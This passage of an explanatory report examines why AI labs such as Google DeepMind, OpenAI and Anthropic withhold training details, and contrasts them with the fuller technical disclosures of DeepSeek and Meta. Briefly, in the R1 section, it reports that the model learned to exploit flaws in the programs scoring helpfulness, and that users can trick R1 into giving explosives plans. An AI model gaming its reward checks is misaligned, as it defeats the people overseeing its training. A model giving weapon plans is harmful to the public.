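It is hard to tell from Google's published papers how much research it withholds. Outsiders don't see a paper that managers have blocked, and a paper held for six months looks much like one that took longer to finish. If DeepMind holds back the work it considers most useful to competitors, it could still publish many papers while keeping its best methods for training language models private. Its statement that it still shares a lot of research is therefore compatible with the scientists' accounts.

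Readers also can't easily tell whether a new Google paper on architecture or training describes something in Gemini, because Google has withheld much of the information about the model that they would need to check. A technique might appear in a paper because Google uses it and no longer minds sharing it, or because Google tried it and decided against it, and its value to a competitor would be very different in each case.

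The scientists' anonymity weakens the evidence, though non-disclosure agreements offer an ordinary explanation for it. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind employees in London were growing frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say. They want to discuss the risks of AI publicly but have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Their complaint is about public statements and doesn't establish any new rule on papers, but people under such agreements have good reason to stay anonymous when describing the company's internal policies.

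In January 2026, Hassabis told Semafor on the record that, because of commercial pressure, some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) also quotes him as calling this "a shame" but "understandable". He was speaking about AI companies generally and gave no details of DeepMind's rules, but he was running the lab at the time, and his remark fits the motive that its scientists had described anonymously nine months earlier.

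### The leadership change and departing researchers

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its operations and now reports to Pichai. Dean left Google the same month to start a company with several colleagues.

Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that some DeepMind engineers saw the change as a further loss of independence from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to the company's Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. That could mean DeepMind chooses its own research topics while Google still limits what it publishes. Closer control by Google would give managers more opportunity to put products first, but it doesn't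 show they have changed the publication rules again.

The existing rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers, who build their reputations largely through papers. Some former employees told the Financial Times that the restrictions were a direct reason they left, according to ITdaily. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

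That coincidence is weak evidence, because a lot else changed in those three years. Current and former staff also cited large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. The most common destination also doesn't fit well with the idea that people left to publish more freely. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, which doesn't disclose its models' architecture or training methods. Another 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

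If the rules caused some of these departures, they may have worked partly against their purpose. A researcher who joins a competitor knows what worked and what failed, including engineering details that labs often left out of their papers even in 2020. Former DeepMind employees can start using their general expertise at a rival as soon as they arrive, even though DeepMind can hold a paper for six months.

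## What reasons do labs give for withholding, and do they hold up?

The reported rules at Google and Hassabis's remarks point to commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained themselves more fully, and between them they give three reasons: to stop rivals copying their work, to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, and to avoid speeding up a race towards more powerful AI. Some critics suspect that labs also fear copyright lawsuits over their training data, but that motive is an inference.

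### How OpenAI's reason changed

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015 and promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and to share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders already had private reservations. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, now the chief executive, had emailed his co-founder Elon Musk a plan that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

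In January 2016 Musk forwarded his colleagues an email from a critic who thought that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that such critics were worried about AI improving very suddenly. If that happened, and an unsafe system were easier to build than a safe one, someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware could use OpenAI's published work to build the unsafe one. Sutskever concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

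OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange when it answered a lawsuit by Musk. The quotation omits the end of Sutskever's sentence, where he wrote that sharing everything was still right in the short and possibly the medium term because it helped with recruitment. So in 2016 he justified future secrecy on safety grounds, but supported openness partly to help with hiring.

On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI promised that "We will not keep information private for private benefit", but allowed for secrecy in the long term where there were safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing safety research would become more important. Neither document gives commercial competition as a reason to publish less.

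In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He told Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, that OpenAI didn't want commercial rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. When an interviewer in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) asked whether safety or money had driven the change, Sutskever replied that models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason, and that the field was in "the competitive phase".

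The main reason in 2023 was therefore one that OpenAI had earlier promised not to act on. One possible defence is that OpenAI needs the money. It says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it could raise as a non-profit. If it has to earn that money from its models, protecting them from competitors also helps fund the mission. This defence holds only if the mission requires OpenAI itself to be among the leaders, which the Charter asserts and many critics would dispute.

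Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly. But his argument was about extremely powerful AI in the future. It doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count when, by his own account, safety was the lesser reason.

### What the Musk trial added

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He claimed he had given OpenAI money on the condition that it be open source and remain a non-profit. In January the judge had called the evidence unclear but let the claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

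In 2022 OpenAI removed the "open source" mission from its founding certificate. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a local television station's running notes, reports the defence's explanation in closing arguments, which was that OpenAI did not want to accelerate its competitors' progress. This places the concern about competitors before the GPT-4 report, but it is weak evidence of motive because it is a reporter's paraphrase of a lawyer's argument made four years after the event. The explanation is also ambiguous, since OpenAI could have wanted to protect revenue or to slow a dangerous race.

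Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the organisation had not open-sourced any of its technology while Musk was there. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's early "About" page, which names Musk as a sponsor and says that the organisation released open-source software tools. Brockman may have meant only its AI models.

The jury deliberated for two hours and rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, and the judge adopted the verdict. The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The trial therefore left open whether OpenAI had ever owed anyone openness. Musk said he would appeal.

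### What a company gains and loses by publishing

Companies have an obvious competitive reason for secrecy, but it is less obvious why they used to publish so much. Besiroglu and colleagues collect several explanations from research on corporate science. A good paper attracts recruits and investors, and shows customers that the company is technically competent. It can also stop a competitor from patenting the same idea. If a company releases code as well, outsiders find bugs and suggest improvements, and new employees may already know how to use it. Some companies profit more directly, as Nvidia does when its published Megatron code for training large language models encourages people to train them on Nvidia chips.

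The cost is that rivals can use the result too. Call the total benefit of publishing R, the number of months by which publication shortens the company's lead m, and the profit from each month of lead v. Publishing pays if:

R > m × v

Publishing the same paper costs a lab more when the lab makes more money from being ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing shortens a lab's lead by two months. If the lead is worth $1 million a month, the lab loses $2 million, which it might make up if the paper helps it hire a few excellent researchers. If the lead is worth $200 million a month, the lab loses $400 million, more than any paper is likely to bring in. OpenAI had no commercial API when it published the GPT-3 paper, but it was selling ChatGPT subscriptions by the time it published the GPT-4 report.

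The benefits of publishing probably fell as well. Besiroglu and colleagues note that companies can attract academics with salaries, computing power and private datasets instead of the chance to publish. A lab that sells access to its model can also show customers how good it is without explaining how it works. User feedback gave OpenAI a substitute for outsiders' improvements. Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped to train GPT-4.

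The value of m matters too, and a lab can easily overestimate it. If former employees would take the method to a rival within a month anyway, publishing it shortens the lead by at most a month.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to these incentives. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examined about 800,000 papers that companies published between 1980 and 2015, using citations in patents to measure who used the research. It found that companies produced more research when they used it themselves and less when rivals used it. This supports the trade-off, but it concerns how much research companies do across many industries. An AI lab may respond to the same pressure by doing as much research as before and keeping it private.

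Besiroglu and colleagues studied 94 machine learning conference papers that presented new models. They estimate that all-academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, and that the rate for all-industry teams was 32 percentage points lower. The sample is small and ends in 2021, and most of the models were far from the frontier. Still, the estimates suggest that companies were already more secretive than universities before the GPT-4 report.

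### Why not patent the methods?

Patents are supposed to solve this problem by giving inventors who publish a method the exclusive right to use it for about 20 years. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, says in a Chinese news article, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with patents, while AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance.

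A patent on a training method would be harder to enforce than one on a drug. A competitor who copies a drug has to sell it, so anyone can buy and analyse it. A lab that copies a training method uses it on its own servers, and the finished model may show no sign of it, so the patent holder would struggle to find out about the copying, let alone prove it. A rival might also avoid the patent by changing a detail of the method.

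Many useful findings would be hard to patent. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas such as mathematical formulas, and a rule like Chinchilla's, that model size and training data should grow together, is close to a formula. Patents also typically take years to obtain, while a language model can be out of date within a year.

Google patented parts of the transformer, but nobody has paid Google for it, according to Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta whom Xu also quotes. A lab that keeps a method secret avoids these problems but loses its protection once the secret gets out.

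### Cottier's forecast

In 2022, before the GPT-4 report, the researcher Ben Cottier listed four incentives for secrecy after studying how models like GPT-3 had spread: keeping an advantage in capabilities, protecting commercial intellectual property, avoiding regulation by attracting less attention, and reducing the harm and bad publicity from misuse of a model. He listed the incentives for openness as talent, funding, users, prestige, the field's custom of openness, and the chance to influence how others develop AI.

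The list includes a motive that labs don't mention. A company that publishes less about its capabilities may give regulators less to react to. This motive doesn't fit the GPT-4 report very well, because OpenAI advertised what the model could do and withheld the details of how it was built.

Cottier was 70% confident that in every year from 2023 until AI transformed society, the top three developers would publish less openly on average than they did in 2022. He named Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but allowed for the list to change. Google and DeepMind have since merged, but the forecast has been right so far whether the third developer is Anthropic or another closed lab. OpenAI did release the gpt-oss weights in 2025, but it kept its leading models closed.

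He was less prepared for how quickly labs would stop publishing technical details. In the models he studied, developers had almost always disclosed the architecture and hyperparameters. He thought they still had a strong incentive to do so, mainly because researchers want credit for work that others can check. Within months, OpenAI had withheld both for GPT-4. Researchers may still want that credit, but this evidently didn't outweigh the commercial reasons for secrecy.

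### Could the missing details help someone misuse a model?

Someone who wants a model to write fraudulent emails or help with a weapon needs access to the model, either through an API, where the lab can refuse requests and close accounts, or by running the weights themselves, where it can't. Knowing the model's parameter count provides neither kind of access. The details that labs withhold mostly help someone who is about to train a large model, and few besides companies, governments and some well-funded research groups can do that.

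| Withheld detail | Use to a misuser without a large training budget | Use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | Almost none | Identifies a design that works at scale |
| Hyperparameters | Almost none | Saves trial runs |
| Chips and training compute | None | Indicates how much hardware to buy |
| Sources of training data | Some, for planting harmful text or extracting private text | Saves work on collecting and mixing data |
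| Method of safety training | Some, for finding ways around refusals | Helps make a product that customers can trust |

On this comparison, preventing misuse is a poor reason to withhold the details in the first three rows, and a better reason to be careful with those in the last two. Yet safety training is among the subjects that the labs' recent documents cover most openly. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, covers training against attacks but not the parameter count. The card is not a full recipe, and customers want to know about safeguards, but a lab worried mainly about misuse would probably make different choices about what to disclose.

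Labs had also treated releasing a model and describing it as separate questions before. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full weights of GPT-2 because it worried about misuse, but it still described the method. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason Google hadn't released its LaMDA model, and that everyone in her management chain was "genuinely worried". Yet Google published the size, training data and hardware of PaLM, a larger model, in 2022. Sutskever blurred this distinction in interviews, where he often defended OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4 by arguing against open-sourcing powerful models. Someone could accept everything he said about releasing weights and still think OpenAI should have published the number of layers.

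The safety argument is stronger if the dangerous reader is another developer. A government or a reckless company could afford to train its own model, and a good technical paper would help it do so sooner. This was the concern in DeepMind's debate about publishing the Chinchilla paper, and it resembles the scenario in Sutskever's 2016 email. Every row of the table is relevant to this version of the argument. But a method that helps a reckless developer also helps an ordinary competitor, so a lab would withhold it for either reason, and outsiders can't tell which one it acted on.

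If safety decided what labs publish, we would expect them to disclose more about weaker models, which pose less risk. But OpenAI never published a main technical paper for GPT-3.5, which was weaker than GPT-4. Google did give parameter counts for the two smallest versions of the first Gemini, but these were built for phones, and developers need to know whether a model will fit on one.

Publishing GPT-4's parameter count can hardly be dangerous now, because in 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and coding. OpenAI still hasn't published the count. Competition doesn't explain the secrecy very well either, because few rivals would now want to copy a model from 2023. Perhaps OpenAI still uses some of the model's methods, or perhaps nobody there has a reason to spend time publishing the details.

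Withholding these details also creates a safety problem. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the AI company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from in order to predict where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. Sutskever accepted that more outside study would be good, and OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems. Researchers can use that access to find failures, but they can't tell from it whether a gap in the training data caused them. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to companies making such decisions alone. She wanted independent third parties to help assess the risks.

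### Avoiding a faster race

Anthropic, by contrast, says it keeps its methods private to avoid speeding up AI progress. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into capabilities work, which makes models better at tasks in general, and two kinds of alignment work, which aim to make models safer or to check whether they are. Anthropic generally doesn't publish the capabilities work, which includes ways of making language models more efficient.

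The concern about speeding up other developers fits what Anthropic withholds better than the misuse argument does, because knowing its architecture and training methods would help them move faster. The concern is also convenient for Anthropic, since a company that cared only about profit would keep the same things secret.

Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained an enormous audience, while Anthropic waited until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That looks like a real sacrifice, although Anthropic could not have known how large the market would be.

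Anthropic also publishes alignment work that it describes as often economically valuable, such as Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. So it doesn't keep everything of commercial value to itself. But the boundary between safety and capabilities is not very clear, and other developers can use an alignment method to build better products whatever its inventors intended. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a way to make models follow people's intentions, and it also helped make ChatGPT so popular. Anthropic acknowledges the debate over whether that work "really" was safety research, and argues that it was.

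The best reply to Anthropic's argument is that releasing a strong model may push rivals to move faster even if its maker publishes nothing about it. ChatGPT's release did this without a technical paper of its own. Anthropic recognises part of the difficulty. It thinks that serious safety research needs frontier models, but that this research must not accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology. According to 许, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that either publishing or secrecy could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

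### The suspected copyright motive

Labs train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, much of which is probably under copyright. When OpenAI released GPT-4, artists and the picture agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators. A detailed list of GPT-4's training sources could help the owners of books and articles bring similar claims against OpenAI.

Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was one reason for withholding the training data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data included no pirated material. His silence is compatible with a legal motive, but any company's lawyers might advise against answering that question, whatever the data contained.

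The GPT-3 paper is more suggestive, because OpenAI was vague about the origin of Books1 and Books2 while disclosing details far more useful to competitors. Concern about copyright would explain why it was vague about the books in particular, although OpenAI may have thought the sources didn't matter.

Fear of lawsuits can't explain most of what is missing from the GPT-4 report, because no publisher could sue over a learning rate or the number of chips used. But it could explain why labs are vague about training data even when they disclose the architecture, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and xAI did with Grok-1. Competition could explain that too, since the data is one of the few advantages a developer can still protect after releasing a model's weights.

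## What do DeepSeek and Meta disclose that the others do not?

The Chinese lab DeepSeek and Meta have disclosed far more about how they trained their models than xAI did for Grok-1 or OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Both released the weights of their strongest language models and published long papers describing the training settings, the hardware and some of their mistakes. DeepSeek was still doing so in 2026, but Meta had stopped by then, at least for its leading model. Neither company has listed the websites and books that its recent models were trained on.

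### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. V3 is a sparse transformer with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. It has 61 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It raised the learning rate to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, kept it there for 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it in stages. It also increased the batch size from 3,072 passages of text to 15,360.

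Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion), counting only the parameters that process each token. Outsiders can't make this estimate for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two closed models in the main results table of DeepSeek's V3 report, where DeepSeek had to leave their architecture and parameter counts blank.

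DeepSeek estimated the cost of training at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The main training run took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer inputs took another 119,000, and post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions, took 5,000. Readers can check the figure for the main run because DeepSeek also reports that it used 14.8 trillion tokens and that each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, which gives 2.664 million.

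DeepSeek says the figure excludes its earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental price for one run, it also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a cluster. It probably excludes some of the work behind the post-training data as well. DeepSeek generated part of that data with an internal version of its R1 model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training is very little for training such a model.

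The price of under $6 million for V3 therefore leaves out research that a company starting from nothing would also have had to pay for. But a rival that reads the report can skip many of the trial experiments, because much of what DeepSeek disclosed came from that research.

### Three methods that others can reuse

DeepSeek describes several of its methods in enough detail for an experienced engineer to rebuild them. One method reduces the memory that attention needs. When a transformer generates a reply, it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. With long texts, these numbers take up a lot of memory, which limits how many users a server can handle at once.

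V3 has 128 attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side, and each has a key and a value of 128 numbers. A standard transformer of this shape would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek compresses them:

c = W₁h, keys = W₂c, values = W₃c

Here h is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents the token, c is a compressed list of 512 numbers, and the three Ws are grids of parameters that the model learns in training. The software stores c and computes the keys and values from it when it needs them. It also stores 64 numbers that record the token's position, for a total of 576 numbers in each layer, about 57 times fewer than the standard design stores. DeepSeek had already used the method in its previous model, V2, and the V3 report repeats the equations and gives all the sizes.

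Another method spreads work evenly across the parts of a sparse model. Most of V3's layers each contain 257 small networks called experts. One processes every token, and a router scores the other 256 to pick eight for each token. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the rest learn little, and the chips that hold those few delay all the others. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

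DeepSeek instead gives each expert an adjustable bonus. The router adds it to the expert's score when choosing experts but leaves it out when combining their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of each overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises that of each underused one by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.600 for a token and an underused one scores 0.598. After two steps, their totals are 0.598 and 0.600, so the router chooses the underused one.

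DeepSeek tested the new method on two smaller models. In the larger one, which had 229 billion parameters, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 70.7 to 74.5, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 68.3 to 67.2. DeepSeek also reports that an ordinary penalty worked just as well when calculated over a whole batch of text instead of passage by passage, so a rival could use either that or the new method. In models with a billion parameters, both reached a prediction error of 2.253, against 2.258 for the passage-by-passage penalty.

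DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Labs usually train with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so software scales each set of numbers to fit. If one number is very large, this scaling pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek scales the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affects only its own group. Each group contains 128 of the values passing through the network, or a 128 × 128 block of parameters.

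The chips also lose precision when they add up a long row of 8-bit products, because they keep only about 14 bits of the running total. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the error reached nearly 2%. Its engineers therefore move the total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive operations, such as attention and the router, at higher precision. DeepSeek compared this scheme with 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each, and the two methods' prediction errors stayed within 0.25% of each other. It also reports that training became unstable when it scaled the values passing through the model in the same square blocks as the parameters.

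### The R1 recipe

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, four months earlier without publishing its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek's method in full.

DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, which had only learned to predict text, and trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program marks them. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. There is also a small reward for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right format. The training algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the others:

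A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward r of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the group provides no useful signal.

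The common alternative, PPO, needs a second model of about the same size to judge how well an unfinished answer is going. This takes much more memory and computing. Long reasoning is also hard to judge partway through, because the model may later correct what it has written. Guo and colleagues report that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than their method on a mathematics test, but did nearly as well after careful tuning.

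R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no demonstrations of reasoning, but the model's answers grew longer and it began to check and revise its work.

Training R1 itself took more stages. DeepSeek first trained the V3 base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning as before. It used the resulting model to write many solutions and kept the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained the V3 base model again on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

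The paper describes several failures, and knowing about them could save a rival time. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. A reward for keeping to one language fixed this but slightly reduced performance. Training on the first few thousand readable examples made the model worse at mathematics, and its AIME score dropped to 59.0% before later stages brought it back up. The model also learned to exploit flaws in the programs that judged helpfulness, so DeepSeek used their rewards only in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests ran too slowly, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work. It also tried and dropped two other methods, which were scoring each step of the reasoning separately and having the model search through a tree of partial solutions.

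### What the Nature version added

DeepSeek's first R1 paper described the stages and the rewards but gave few of the settings. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, which is rare for papers on leading language models. The revised paper, which has a long supplement, adds the learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps. It also breaks down the questions used for reinforcement learning, including 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming and 22,000 in science. Training R1 on top of V3 cost about $294,000, according to the paper, at the same rental price of $2 an hour.

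DeepSeek also discloses more about safety in the longer version. It rates R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It warns that people can trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more practical. It acknowledges that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

In the most sensitive addition, Guo and colleagues state that DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models. But some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check this account because DeepSeek has not released the dataset. It has not released R1's training questions either.

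### DeepSeek's reports since R1

DeepSeek still publishes its models' architecture, which OpenAI withholds. Its December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a new form of attention that examines only selected parts of a long text, and says that reinforcement learning used more than a tenth as much compute as the main training run. The report on its next generation, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has about nine pages on architecture, compared with five in the V3 report, and covers a different optimiser, new ways to compress attention and training with 4-bit numbers.

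DeepSeek also published the sizes of both V4 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, so training V4-Pro took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as V3. For post-training, DeepSeek built specialist models for different subjects, then trained a single model to imitate them all. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, an article based on the report, V4-Pro needs 10% as much attention memory as V3.2 for an input of a million tokens.

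DeepSeek's newest model, V4.1-Flash, is harder to analyse from its launch announcement. DeepSeek says the model has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The usual formula for training compute takes a single number of active parameters, so a reader would need to know how many training tokens went through each part of the model. The announcement also mentions "new pre-training methods" without explaining them. There is a separate technical report, and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide for people who run the model on their own servers, cites it for advice on how long the model should reason.

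DeepSeek discloses much less about data. In its card for V4, it names two categories of data for the main training run: public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI described GPT-4's data in almost the same way in 2023.

### Meta's logbook and the Llama 3 paper

Meta's openness about training goes back to May 2022, when Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) presented OPT, a series of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was about as capable as GPT-3. They wanted researchers to be able to study such models, which was difficult when companies offered access only through an API. With the models, they released their code and the logbook that engineers kept while training the largest one.

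The logbook recorded the kind of work that OpenAI left out of the GPT-3 paper. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. A lab planning its first large run could learn from the logbook how many people to keep on call.

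*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) is Meta's fullest account of a leading model. The largest Llama 3 model is a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters in 126 layers. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12 times as much as DeepSeek later used for V3. The paper also gives the peak learning rate (0.00008), the batch sizes and the chip utilisation (38% to 43%).

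Meta also explained how it chose the model's size. It trained small models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters on several fixed budgets of compute, the largest of them 10²² FLOP. For each budget it found the size that gave the lowest prediction error, and then fitted a curve for the best number of training tokens:

tokens = A × C^α

C is the compute, and Meta gives A as 0.29 and α as 0.53. Meta reports that the optimum on the curve for its full compute budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. That is about 41 tokens per parameter, twice as many as DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

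Putting the printed values into the formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens instead. Meta probably cut the numbers off after two digits, and at this scale adding 0.01 to α raises the answer by 80%. So a rival couldn't safely plan a large training run from the printed formula, although it could copy the ratio of tokens to parameters or repeat the experiment.

Meta also predicted test scores. It first used the small models to estimate the probability the large one would assign to the correct answers on a benchmark. It then used that probability and its older Llama 2 models to estimate the score. On a set of school science questions, the prediction was only slightly too low, although the final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. OpenAI had made similar forecasts for GPT-4, but published neither the fitted values nor the compute.

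"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" spends several pages on Meta's training data, which was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta chose this mix by training small models on different ones. It removed duplicate pages and lines that appeared too often. It also had Llama 2 label some pages as good or bad, then trained smaller models on those labels to rate the rest. Leaving in formatting marks made the model worse. These details are useful to a competitor, but it still has to find its own text.

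### The log of failures

Meta recorded 466 interruptions over 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model. Of these, 47 were for planned maintenance and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Because the chips work in step, a single failure can force the whole job to restart.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU main memory | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
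| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Everything else | 30 |

Meta attributes 58.7% of these interruptions to GPUs, but the counts in its table give 64%. The slip matters little to anyone planning a cluster, and readers can find it only because Meta published the counts.

The paper also reports that software handled nearly all the failures and that engineers had to step in substantially only three times. The chips spent more than 90% of the period on useful training. Afternoon heat slowed them by 1% to 2%, and when thousands of them paused or restarted together, the data centre's power use changed by tens of megawatts. Companies that have run clusters this large already know such things, so these details probably helped newcomers more than they helped OpenAI or Google.

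### Why V3 was cheaper than Llama 3

The two papers let outsiders compare the models' training compute and test results, which they can't do for GPT-4. A later revision of the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 3 model, 11 times as many as for V3. At DeepSeek's rental price, those hours would cost about $62 million. Yet V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

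Dividing training compute by GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip for both DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's model. DeepSeek therefore did not get much more arithmetic out of each chip than Meta did, even though it used 8-bit numbers. V3 was cheaper to train mainly because it uses only 37 billion parameters per token and so needed far fewer operations. Sparse models like V3 are harder to run efficiently because the chips have to keep sending tokens to one another, and DeepSeek's engineering probably went largely into making up for that.

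This comparison is rough because the formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, but it shows a competitor where to look for savings. Meta had rejected a sparse design for Llama 3 because it expected a dense model to train more stably. Five months after the Llama 3 paper, DeepSeek reported that V3's training had run without any serious instability.

### Meta's turn towards secrecy

Meta released Llama 4, which uses a sparse design, in April 2025. It published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, with a blog post and a model card but no paper like the one for Llama 3. The card still listed basic figures, including Maverick's 400 billion parameters, the 17 billion it uses per token and the roughly 22 trillion tokens it was trained on. Meta left out other details that the Llama 3 paper had included, such as the learning rate schedule and the record of failures during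 training.

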